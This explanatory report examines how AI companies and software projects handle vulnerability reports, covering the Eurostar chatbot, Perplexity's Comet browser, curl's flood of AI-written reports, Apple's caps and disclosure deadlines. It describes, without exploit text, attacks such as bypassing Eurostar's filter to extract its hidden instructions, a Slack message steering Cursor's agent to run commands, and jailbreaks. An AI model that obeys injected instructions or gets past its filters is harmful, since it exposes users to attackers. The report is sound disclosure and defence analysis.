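The first reviewer could not easily tell whether the report was valid, because language models routinely generate false names, dates and diagnoses that look authentic, and a made-up medical record can look just like a stolen one. A reviewer who enters the same prompt and sees nothing unusual may easily conclude that the model made up the original answer.

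If a leak is rare, failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model invented the original answer. Suppose a reviewer initially considers a leak and an invention equally likely, and a real leak would reappear in 1% of attempts. Twenty attempts would then all fail about 82% of the time even if the leak were real (0.99²⁰). If the answer was a one-off invention, they would all fail almost every time. Twenty failures therefore lower the probability of a real leak only from 50% to about 45% (0.82 ÷ 1.82). These numbers are illustrative, but a leak that depends on what another user is doing at the same moment could easily reappear in fewer than 1% of attempts.

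A better test is to check what the model received. If OpenAI's servers fed the text into that session, the model copied it, and engineers can trace where it came from. If they didn't, the model either invented the text or reproduced it from its training data. Only the company can check this. Someone who finds a stranger's data by accident has had no chance to plant a random code in a second account beforehand.

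Uzonyi recommends a separate queue for such reports, with a reviewer who can check the logs before anyone closes a report as not reproducible. He also wants reviewers to check whether personal data is authentic when it is detailed and consistent. Models can invent consistent details too, so this is weak evidence of a leak, but it should be enough to justify looking up one session.

Giving outside reviewers access to conversation logs would create another privacy risk, so the company's staff would have to check the reports, including many about data that turned out to be fictional. Searching only the session named in the report would be much less intrusive than searching every user's files for a matching record.

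Uzonyi may have made his report harder to assess by labelling it "prompt injection". By his own later account, there was no attack and nobody had injected anything, so a reviewer who relied on the label would have looked for hostile instructions and found none.

### Lost messages at Eurostar

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe, didn't answer the first report about its chatbot, even though it had a reporting channel and a published policy inviting outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The report came from Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm that Eurostar hadn't hired.

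City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar's disclosure address on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, and got no reply. On 7 July the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The head of security told the firm to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done.

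Some weeks later Eurostar said it had no record of the report. After the first email, it had handed its disclosure programme to an outside provider and opened a new page with a form, and it lost the earlier messages in the move. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes Donald wondering how many other reports had disappeared the same way. Eurostar eventually found the original email and acknowledged overlooking it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, 194 days after the first report.

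#### The remark about blackmail

Ken Munro, the managing partner of Pen Test Partners, asked Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn to confirm that the reports had arrived. According to Security.NL's Dutch-language article *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, the answer was that "some" people see this as blackmail. Headlines said that Eurostar had accused the researchers of blackmail, which is a little more direct than the reported exchange.

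The remark is still alarming to hear from someone whose help you need. Companies do receive messages from strangers who claim to have found a flaw and want money to keep quiet, so some wariness is understandable. But Donald says his firm made no threat, and no published account mentions a demand for payment. If Pen Test Partners has described the exchange fully, the remark had no basis.

All of these reports rely on the firm's account. In the statements City AM quotes, Eurostar does not address the remark. It said that it encourages responsible disclosure, reviews reports carefully and had dealt "promptly" with any issues found during early testing. Eurostar may have acted promptly once it found the email, but the process as a whole was not prompt.

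#### How serious were the flaws?

Pen Test Partners described four weaknesses. Eurostar's server checked only the newest message in a conversation against its content rules, so Donald could get text past the filter in an older message. He used this to make the model reveal its hidden instructions and its name. He could also make the chatbot return web code that ran in his own chat window. Finally, the server accepted made-up IDs for conversations and messages.

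Eurostar replied that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Donald agreed that he hadn't exposed other users' data, and his firm hadn't tried to access anyone else's conversation. He was concerned about what might happen if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings or customer accounts.

Critics of the findings thought most of them weren't vulnerabilities. They argued that getting around the filter only changed how the chatbot behaved for Donald, and that the hidden instructions contained no secrets worth stealing. The web code ran only in the browser of the person who put it there. The unchecked identifiers might have let an attacker plant code in a stranger's conversation, but nobody showed that this worked.

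The critics are largely right about impact. Based on the published evidence, the report contained one minor bug in how the website displayed the model's answers, plus several weaknesses that Eurostar should fix before expanding what the chatbot can do. Donald might have shown a greater impact by trying to carry harmless code from one of his own conversations into another, if Eurostar's rules allowed that test.

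None of this justifies Eurostar's silence, because it couldn't know the flaws were minor until somebody read the report. The next message to the same address might have described an open customer database. Eurostar could have replied that it considered the risk low and would fix the display bug, which would have left Pen Test Partners with much less to complain about.

It isn't certain what Eurostar fixed. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the repairs before publishing, but also quotes Donald as saying he still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

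### Perplexity and the Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, read research about Comet, its web browser with an AI assistant that can act for the user, and rejected it outright. In November 2025 SquareX, a browser security firm, claimed that two hidden extensions built into Comet, which users couldn't switch off, let Perplexity's website run programs on a user's computer. Browsers normally prevent this because a single hacked site could then take over the computers of everyone who visits it.

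SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November, according to Particle News' *Perplexity Quietly Disables Hidden Comet API*. It published its findings 15 days later, on 19 November. Its demonstration ended with Comet launching ransomware.

Perplexity called claims of a vulnerability in its Comet browser "entirely false" and an example of fake security research, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. The company said the attack requires someone to turn on developer mode, give consent and install an extension by hand. A person who does all that for an attacker has already given up a good deal of control, and could probably be persuaded to install ordinary malware instead.

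SquareX's press release, which TechIntelPro reposted as *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust*, confirms that the researchers disguised a malicious extension as one of Comet's own and installed it manually. This is a good objection to the demonstration, because an attacker couldn't have done the same to a stranger just by sending a link.

Perplexity's three conditions don't address SquareX's main worry about the design, which was that someone who broke into Perplexity's website, or tricked one of its employees, could run programs on every Comet user's computer. Users wouldn't need to install anything for this to happen. SquareX didn't demonstrate such an attack, and it had no evidence that Perplexity had misused the function.

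The attack then stopped working from one day to the next, failing with a message that the function was not enabled, SquareX told Hackread (*Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control*). Perplexity had released no public notice of the update, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*.

A company may disable a function without admitting that it was dangerous, perhaps because few people use it or because it isn't worth arguing over. But Perplexity could hardly have disabled a function that didn't exist. Most likely, the function was too powerful for a browser, but SquareX hadn't shown a realistic way for an outsider to reach it. Both companies had reasons to exaggerate. SquareX sells browser security and gains from alarming headlines about browsers, and Perplexity wants people to trust Comet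 with their accounts.

Perplexity doesn't treat every researcher this way. It says it worked directly with Brave, which makes a competing browser, to find and fix another Comet flaw in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

### When a company is right to say no

Many reports deserve rejection, and reviewers who accepted everything would soon have no time for the serious ones. The Eurostar critics asked whether the flaw could harm anyone other than the tester, which is a common and reasonable test.

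In Donald's test, Eurostar's chat window ran code that it shouldn't have, but the code ran in his own window. *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar flaw that could affect other people. A malicious shared link could run an attacker's code in a signed-in user's ChatGPT session and read that user's private chats. OpenAI fixed that flaw, which had a P1 rating.

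Researchers can also earn a lot of money by finding flaws in customer-service chatbots when those flaws can harm third parties. According to *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026), Inti De Ceukelaire, who works for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, made more than $50,000 by testing such chatbots over a few weekends. In one attack, a feature that emails customers a copy of their chat sent a fraudulent message to somebody else from the company's own address, so the recipient would have had good reason to trust it.

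The test works less well for safety flaws, because the person harmed may be the user. A security team can reasonably decline to handle such a report, but the company still needs someone to read it.

A company can also reject a report when the tester has gained nothing they weren't already allowed to have. Leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot, are a typical example. Some developers, including Anthropic, publish theirs. Revealing a prompt is harmless if it only tells the chatbot to be polite but serious if it contains a password, so the reviewer has to read what leaked before deciding.

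Companies also reject some reports because they can't fix the underlying weakness in the model, but a simple change to the product around it may solve the problem. Eurostar couldn't make its model impossible to manipulate, but it could use ordinary web programming to check every message in a conversation and stop the website from running code in the model's answers. Such a rejection is sound only if the company has considered restricting the model's access to data or the actions it can take, as well as retraining it.

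### How to judge a rejection

A researcher usually sees only a short message and a change of status, but even these contain clues.

| What to look at | Suggests a sound rejection | Suggests a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Not reproducible" | The reviewer gives the version, the settings and the number of attempts | The reviewer gives none of these, or tried a rare flaw once |
| "Intended behaviour" | The reviewer points to a current public page that explains it | The reviewer relies on internal instructions, or on a label that users misread |
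| "Hallucination" | Someone has checked what the model received in that session | Someone has only entered the prompt again |
| "No impact" | The reply explains why only the tester can suffer | The reply ignores a second account or an outside recipient in the evidence |
| "Duplicate" | The earlier report is still open, or led to a fix | Someone closed the earlier report without a fix |
| "Requires unlikely steps" | Every route to the flaw needs those steps | Only the demonstration needs them |

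None of these clues is conclusive. An overworked reviewer may send a careless reply to a worthless report, and a polite, detailed reply can still be wrong. A quiet change to the product soon after a rejection may suggest that the report was valid, but companies often change their products for unrelated reasons.

Who made the decision also matters. A researcher can ask whether the company's own staff have seen the report, and asking this at Lovable might have exposed the problem in February.

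A researcher challenging a rejection has a better chance with a short reply that adds something new than with the same report, which a reviewer will probably mark as a duplicate. If the reviewer called the behaviour intended, the researcher can ask for the page that tells users about it. If the reviewer couldn't reproduce the flaw, the researcher can supply the session identifier and ask for a check of the logs. If the reviewer saw no impact, a harmless demonstration between two test accounts may change their mind. If the demonstration fails, the reviewer was probably right.

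## How do large numbers of poor reports affect the good ones?

Poor reports take up time that reviewers need for good ones. A valid report may then wait for weeks, get a hasty rejection, or run into a limit that the company set to keep bad reports out. Language models have added to the load by making convincing reports much easier to write. Most of the evidence comes from conventional software, where some maintainers publish detailed figures, but AI companies use many of the same reporting platforms.

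### Cheap to write, slow to check

Writing a detailed vulnerability report used to take some knowledge of the code, so the detail suggested that the author had done some work. A language model can now supply the same detail for a flaw that doesn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report of a crash in curl, a free program for transferring data. The crash was in a function that curl doesn't have, and the report included an invented debugging session as evidence.

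Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in 2024 that his team could usually dismiss obvious rubbish within minutes, but that long, well-written rubbish took much longer. In 2025 he estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl.

His slides also include an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, checking them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. This is a vendor's estimate, and few companies would spend half an hour on every finding, but even at three minutes each, checking them would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

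Reports have become easier to check in one respect. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they now often include working code that triggers the problem, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce. The reviewer still has to decide whether the bug is a security problem and how serious it is, and Stenberg says that AI models and human reporters are both bad at judging this.

### Why curl stopped paying

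The curl project ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to the end of January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's reports were what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls "AI slop", and he suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote many of the others.

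He had already tried milder measures, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software. When he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, a few did, but later people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Stenberg hoped that ending the bounty would remove the incentive to make things up. But money can't be the whole explanation. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

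The number of reports fell at first, then rose again from March 2026. The project was soon receiving more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate, without paying for any of them. But the invented reports had almost disappeared. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes this mostly to better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same change. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some people from guessing, but it probably wasn't the main reason the reports improved.

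#### Real bugs, wrong label

Most of the weak reports that curl receives now describe real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. On 5 November 2026 the project received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. It came from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source code, and curl had asked to take part. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what his team made of them:

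| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect finding came with a suggested change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

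### The maintainers' side

People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replies that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how someone found it would leave curl's users exposed. The project also can't quietly drop minor vulnerabilities, because Stenberg expects that if it refuses to give one a CVE number, somebody else will assign one on appeal (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

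Stenberg describes his colleagues as overloaded and sums up their plan as "We aim to not drown." In another post, he wrote that he was spending almost all his working days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He would like companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but doesn't expect many to. He also complains that reporters argue at length for a higher severity rating but rarely help write the fix.

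In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and as far as he could tell, no paying customer suffered. He believed that one report had reached his private address during the break, and he ignored it. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether the break had helped attackers.

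According to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, curl was getting about ten new reports a day. Two days later the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could share the work. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use those flaws.

### What HackerOne's figures measure

HackerOne, which sees many more programmes than curl does, said in an April 2026 press release that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. It also said that its customers or reviewers had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, and that this share had held steady. If so, the number of exploitable findings also grew by about 76%. The release advertised a new service for validating reports, so HackerOne had an interest in making the volume of reports look large and worth sorting through.

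The growth has left more good reports unresolved. According to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*, the number of valid reports still open rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, while the average time to resolve a critical one fell 61%. Companies seem to be dealing with the worst flaws faster and leaving more of the others open.

In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the 210% rise in "valid AI reports" refers to reports about flaws in AI products, such as prompt injection, not reports written by AI. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* gives a better figure for those, counting more than 1,100 submissions by automated agents, nearly half of them valid. A reviewer who rejected every automated submission would have discarded roughly 500 valid reports.

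### How good reports get lost

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, about the same share as the curl project received in 2025. Its reviewers reject 10% of the valid reports and accept 5% of the invalid ones. Then the queue grows and the reviewers rush, so they reject 30% of the valid reports. The table gives the average results.

| | Careful review | Rushed review |
|---|---|---|
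| Valid reports accepted | 45 | 35 |
| Valid reports rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Invalid reports rejected | 902.5 | 902.5 |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.8% | 93.8% |

When reviewers rush, they wrongly reject 30% of valid reports, three times as many as they otherwise would. Their overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and more than 98% of their rejections are still correct. The company can therefore truthfully defend its reviewers' record, even though a researcher with a valid report has good reason to be angry.

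A manager could easily miss the problem. If she rechecked 100 random rejections from the rushed review, she would have about a 19% chance of finding no mistakes. She would learn more by slipping some reports she already knows are valid into the queue. If she added 20, careful reviewers would reject two on average and rushed reviewers six. The test would take some of the reviewers' time, but it would measure how often they wrongly reject valid reports, which their overall accuracy doesn't show.

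### A valid report from a beginner

A company can't safely save time by ignoring reports from beginners who use AI. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes spending six hours on his first attempt to find a vulnerability, with help from two free AI models.

One of the models suggested that he look at add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for running websites. He chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 active installations, and found a flaw that could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. He reported it to Patchstack, a WordPress security company, and received confirmation 24 hours later. The flaw now has a CVE number.

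This is one success, and Otto covers security for a living, so he knew more than most beginners about where to send a report. We can't tell from his case how many other beginners spend six hours and submit nonsense. But a practical test for any attempt to reduce the number of bad reports is whether somebody like Otto could still get a report through.

### Apple's cap on reports

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day waiting period. Apple said it did this because AI-generated submissions were growing across the industry, according to 9to5Mac. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* cites the Financial Times on what happened next to Bynario, an Italian security startup.

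Apple's limit on bug bounty submissions stopped the startup Bynario from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. The flaw was one of more than 50 bugs that Bynario had found in macOS, the Mac's operating system, in three weeks using ChatGPT. Bynario had sent Apple only eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before the restriction, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Its chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market, though that price appears to be untested.

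Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* notes that an Apple security advisory credits Pesoli and two other researchers with a flaw, which appears to be the same one. The report therefore seems to have reached Apple, but most researchers can't rely on press coverage to get their reports to a company.

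Apple says that researchers can "easily request an increase" to the limit, but they have to know the limit exists, and 9to5Mac found that hardly anyone had heard of it before August. The same outlet had earlier reported that Apple cut some of its rewards for macOS flaws. The reward for a full bypass of the system that controls apps' access to private data, for example, had dropped from $30,500 to $5,000. Researchers are more tempted to sell a flaw elsewhere when the reward is lower or when they can't submit a report.

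An opinion piece on 9to5Mac argues that Apple shouldn't cap researchers' reports because attackers face no cap. That is a good reason to want every serious report to get through, but lifting the cap wouldn't give Apple more reviewers. It is reasonable to ask someone with 50 findings to send the most serious ones first. If minor reports have already filled a researcher's quota, though, the cap can block an urgent one. Apple could let researchers swap a minor report for an urgent one, or review serious claims separately.

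A cap on the number of reports each person can send has little effect on most beginners, since they have only one to send. It is harder on a beginner who uses up the quota on weak reports and then finds a serious flaw.

### Deposits and reputation scores

Under a deposit system, people would pay to submit a report and get the money back if the report was valid. Someone who sent hundreds of guesses would lose a lot of money, while a researcher with one good report would risk only a small sum.

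That researcher would still lose money when reviewers make mistakes. In the rushed review above, a person with a valid report would have a 30% chance of losing the deposit. A beginner is also less likely to know whether the finding is valid, and may be a student or live somewhere with few ways to pay abroad. Stenberg decided against a fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with real findings. He hasn't ruled out introducing one later.

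Reputation systems are free to join but favour people who already have a record. On HackerOne, a researcher loses points when a programme closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this worried established users a little but hardly worried new ones, who could start again with another account.

Programmes can respond by restricting new accounts. GitHub uses a researcher's track record to decide their initial access to its bounty, according to eSecurity Planet. Stenberg has asked for limits based on an account's age and how many reports it sends. These measures make disposable accounts less useful, but they also restrict honest beginners, whose accounts are new too. It would be fairer to let every newcomer send one report and allow more after a valid one, even if newcomers have to wait longer for an answer.

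### Required proof

Proof is often a better filter than reputation because it concerns the report rather than its author. Apple has built Target Flags into its operating systems, which researchers can capture to show how much control an attack gained, so Apple's staff don't have to work this out from a written description. For its top rewards, Apple requires a working exploit and, where applicable, a captured flag. It can pay for a confirmed flag before fixing the flaw.

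Requiring a working attack would once have kept out many beginners, since building one takes more skill than noticing a bug. AI tools have made building one easier. They can also produce fake evidence, so the proof has to be something the reviewer can run or check. The fake curl report, for example, included a debugging session that would have looked fine to anyone who only read it.

Requiring proof is harder for AI products. Retrieving a planted code can show that an assistant leaks data, but no equivalent test can prove that a chatbot's advice is dangerous. A beginner on a free account may be unable to afford the hundreds of runs needed to measure a rare flaw. A strict proof requirement can also push people to run more intrusive tests than the company would want.

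### Automated triage

Companies also use AI to sort AI-assisted reports. Submissions to Wordfence, a WordPress security company, had risen 453% since October 2025, according to its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The company's staff now use several AI agents to speed up triage.

A general-purpose model can summarise a report, but it needs information about the product to judge one. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes giving the model the product's design, its known bugs and the rules for duplicates and evidence. Human reviewers still make the final decision.

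This requires no extra work from a first-time researcher and could get them a faster answer. But a beginner may describe a real flaw in unusual terms, and a model trained on experts' reports could rank it too low for a person to look at. Outdated instructions would also do at least as much damage as they did at Lovable, because the model would apply them to every report. Before letting the system close reports by itself, a company could use the same test as the manager above, running known valid reports through it, including some written by beginners.

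## When should a finding be made public?

The main reason to wait before publishing a reported flaw is that, until a fix exists, publication gives attackers a method that users may have no defence against. This reason is strongest when only the maker can fix the flaw. For example, customers can stop using a chatbot that mixes up their conversations, but they can't repair it.

The argument for publishing is that people can't avoid a danger they don't know about. Someone who learns that an email assistant leaks messages can immediately disconnect it from their inbox. Publication also puts pressure on a developer that has stopped answering reports, though it is harder to tell how much this speeds up repairs.

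A middle course is to announce that a report exists without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google's Project Zero does this within roughly a week of sending a report. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Users learn little they can act on, but the vendor knows that people are watching the date. Attackers learn roughly where to look, which matters more for a small product with only one or two features.

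### Anand's case against 90 days

A 90-day disclosure window protects users only if no attacker finds the same flaw before it ends. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that AI had made it far more likely that an attacker would. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his examples.

In April, Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let people complete purchases without paying. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found the flaw and not reported it.

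He also tested how quickly an attacker could make use of a newly released fix. After the makers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, released several security patches, he used a language model to work out from the changed code how to attack a site that hadn't installed them. This took 30 minutes, while skilled people used to need days for the same work. The attack could only knock a site offline, and he ran it against his own test application.

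The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a serious flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

Anand chose striking cases to support his argument, all involving conventional software. The shop's flaw was also easy to exploit, so it may have been easier to find than most. His examples show that 90 days can be much too long, but they don't show how often it is.

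The React case is instead about how long to hold back details after a fix. Secrecy then achieves little if attackers can read the patch. It may still help with a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, because outsiders never see the changed code. But its users have nothing to install, so there is less reason to delay once the fix works.

### How much does rediscovery matter?

If attackers rediscover a particular flaw at a constant daily rate, r, the chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is 1 − e^(−rT). This simple model only illustrates how much that chance depends on r, because the true rate is unknown and surely varies between flaws.

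| Days of secrecy | 0.2% a day | 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 13% |
| 30 | 6% | 45% |
| 60 | 11% | 70% |
| 90 | 16% | 83% |

A finding will probably stay secret for 90 days at the lower rate, but probably not at the higher rate, where the chance of it staying secret for even 30 days is close to 50%.

We can't tell from Anand's shop which column to use, because nobody knows the ratio of hostile finders to honest ones. Honest people sent ten more reports in the six weeks after the first one, or about 0.24 a day. If there was one hostile finder for every 100 honest ones, the chance that a hostile person would find the flaw was about 0.24% a day, or 19% over 90 days. If there was one for every ten, the chance over 90 days was 88%.

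The model also leaves out the biggest drawback of publishing, that it reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. Suppose a fix will take 90 days whatever the researcher does. If she keeps quiet and there is a 2% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw, at least one attacker will know about it for an average of 48 of those days. If she publishes immediately, all of them can know for the full 90. Publishing immediately would have to bring the fix forward to day 48 just to keep the number of days of exposure the same, and far more attackers would know during those days. If the daily chance were 0.2%, the fix would have to arrive by about day eight.

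A high rate of rediscovery is a good reason for makers to work faster, but a weaker reason for researchers to publish before a fix. Publishing early is easier to justify if users can protect themselves, or if a maker won't start work until it faces a deadline.

### Why deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero's plan to cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 by January 2028 rests partly on the same concern about rediscovery. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so negotiating over each one has become unmanageable. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

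Anthropic will shorten its own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch appears before it publishes full technical details.

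Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out that the new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports to others, not generally to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. An outsider who finds a flaw in Claude can't assume the deadlines apply, but could fairly ask Anthropic to accept them.

The two policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect the disclosure date. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. That may be right, but the harm also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw. Project Zero can ignore severity because it reports only substantial vulnerabilities. Researchers whose findings range from rude answers to leaked medical records have more reason to follow Anthropic's policy.

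Vendors warned Project Zero that a tight deadline could make them fix the flaws it reports before more severe ones reported by others. They also feared that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying, which is partly why the team is shortening it in stages. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*.

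Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. This is encouraging, but Project Zero's reports are unusually clear and come from a famous team. Her figures don't rule out the vendors' concern, because maintainers could have met the deadline by putting off something worse.

Some AI flaws will take longer to fix than any of these deadlines allow. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It would be reasonable to do the same for flaws that require retraining a model, but not for a server flaw that shows one customer another's files.

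Publication is harder to time when a flaw affects several makers' products. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws across seven AI coding agents, four of which still had no patch at publication. Waiting for the slowest maker would let that company block publication. A single publication date is probably fairest, provided the researcher gives each maker the same notice.

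### Should prompt injection stay secret?

Delaying publication of a prompt injection may achieve nothing. The essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that makers can't fix the underlying weakness, so privately reporting each successful prompt creates a false sense of security. A maker blocks one wording and calls the flaw fixed, then somebody finds another, often the same day. Meanwhile, users never learn how much risk they accept when they let an assistant act for them.

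The essay compares malicious prompts to malware. Security companies share new malware openly and don't report each one to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in their operating systems. But they can share it as a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without letting anyone run it. Prompts have no good equivalent, because a slightly reworded prompt no longer matches the fingerprint, and publishing the text lets others use the attack. A researcher can still show what the assistant did without publishing the exact prompt.

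Makers can also close particular routes to harm. In 2025, researchers showed that a message in Slack, a workplace chat service, could make Cursor's coding assistant change a settings file. CyberScoop reported that Cursor then ran the attacker's commands before the user could reject the change. According to BeyondMachines, Cursor patched this in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025. Other hostile messages may still manipulate the model, but the patch made users safer by closing that route to their computers.

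The essay supports private disclosure of flaws in an agent's architecture (what it can access and do), but objects to treating each prompt as a separate vulnerability. That distinction is sensible. If the maker can block the attack, the researcher should allow the usual time for a fix before publishing. If the maker plans no change, the researcher should soon tell users what the product can be made to do and which features to switch off.

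### Details that should stay private after a fix

A finding can normally be made public once the flaw is fixed, but some information remains dangerous after the fix. If a jailbreak makes a model explain how to produce a biological weapon, the explanation is still useful to an attacker after the model's maker has blocked the prompt. The prompt may also work on other companies' models, including downloaded copies that no maker can update.

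The researcher can publish details such as which model failed, how often, and how long the maker took to respond. The prompt and the answers should go only to the affected makers, or to a coordinator that can store them securely. The same applies to strangers' private records, even after the maker has closed the leak.

This kind of secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the researcher's claim and lets a maker dismiss it as exaggerated without fear of contradiction. An expert who works for neither side could examine the withheld material and publish only a conclusion.

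### Mindgard and Cursor

On 14 July 2026 Mindgard, an AI security firm, published full details of a flaw in Cursor that it believed was still unpatched. On Windows, Cursor could run a malicious program when a user opened a project containing it, without a further click or a warning. The flaw was serious because programmers routinely open projects written by strangers. The attack didn't involve the AI model.

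Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 13–15 January 2026 | Mindgard appeals on LinkedIn for a contact. Cursor's head of security blames a failed automatic invitation and invites the firm to a private HackerOne programme |
| 16 January | A reviewer closes the report as out of scope. Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
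| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| 16 February–1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and hears nothing from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes, 211 days after its first report |

A 90-day deadline would have expired on 15 March. Mindgard wrote that it preferred coordinated disclosure but had seen no sign that Cursor was working on a fix or warning its customers. It concluded that secrecy no longer served users. It also explained how users could protect themselves. Companies could stop Windows from running such programs inside project folders, and individuals could open untrusted projects in an isolated environment.

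Keeping the flaw secret also protected users less by then. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026), another security firm, Cymulate, had described the same kind of flaw in several AI coding tools on 4 June. An attacker who read that could easily have thought to check Cursor for it.

#### Cursor's answer

In a forum post on 15 July, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor maintained that the flaw was outside the scope of its bug bounty because customers decide which projects to open. It stressed that only Windows users were affected and recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts what untrusted folders can do. It also took responsibility for failing to "close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

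The scope of Cursor's bounty determines what the company pays for, but has little bearing on whether its customers were in danger. Customers also couldn't weigh a risk nobody had told them about. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), listed by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as high severity.

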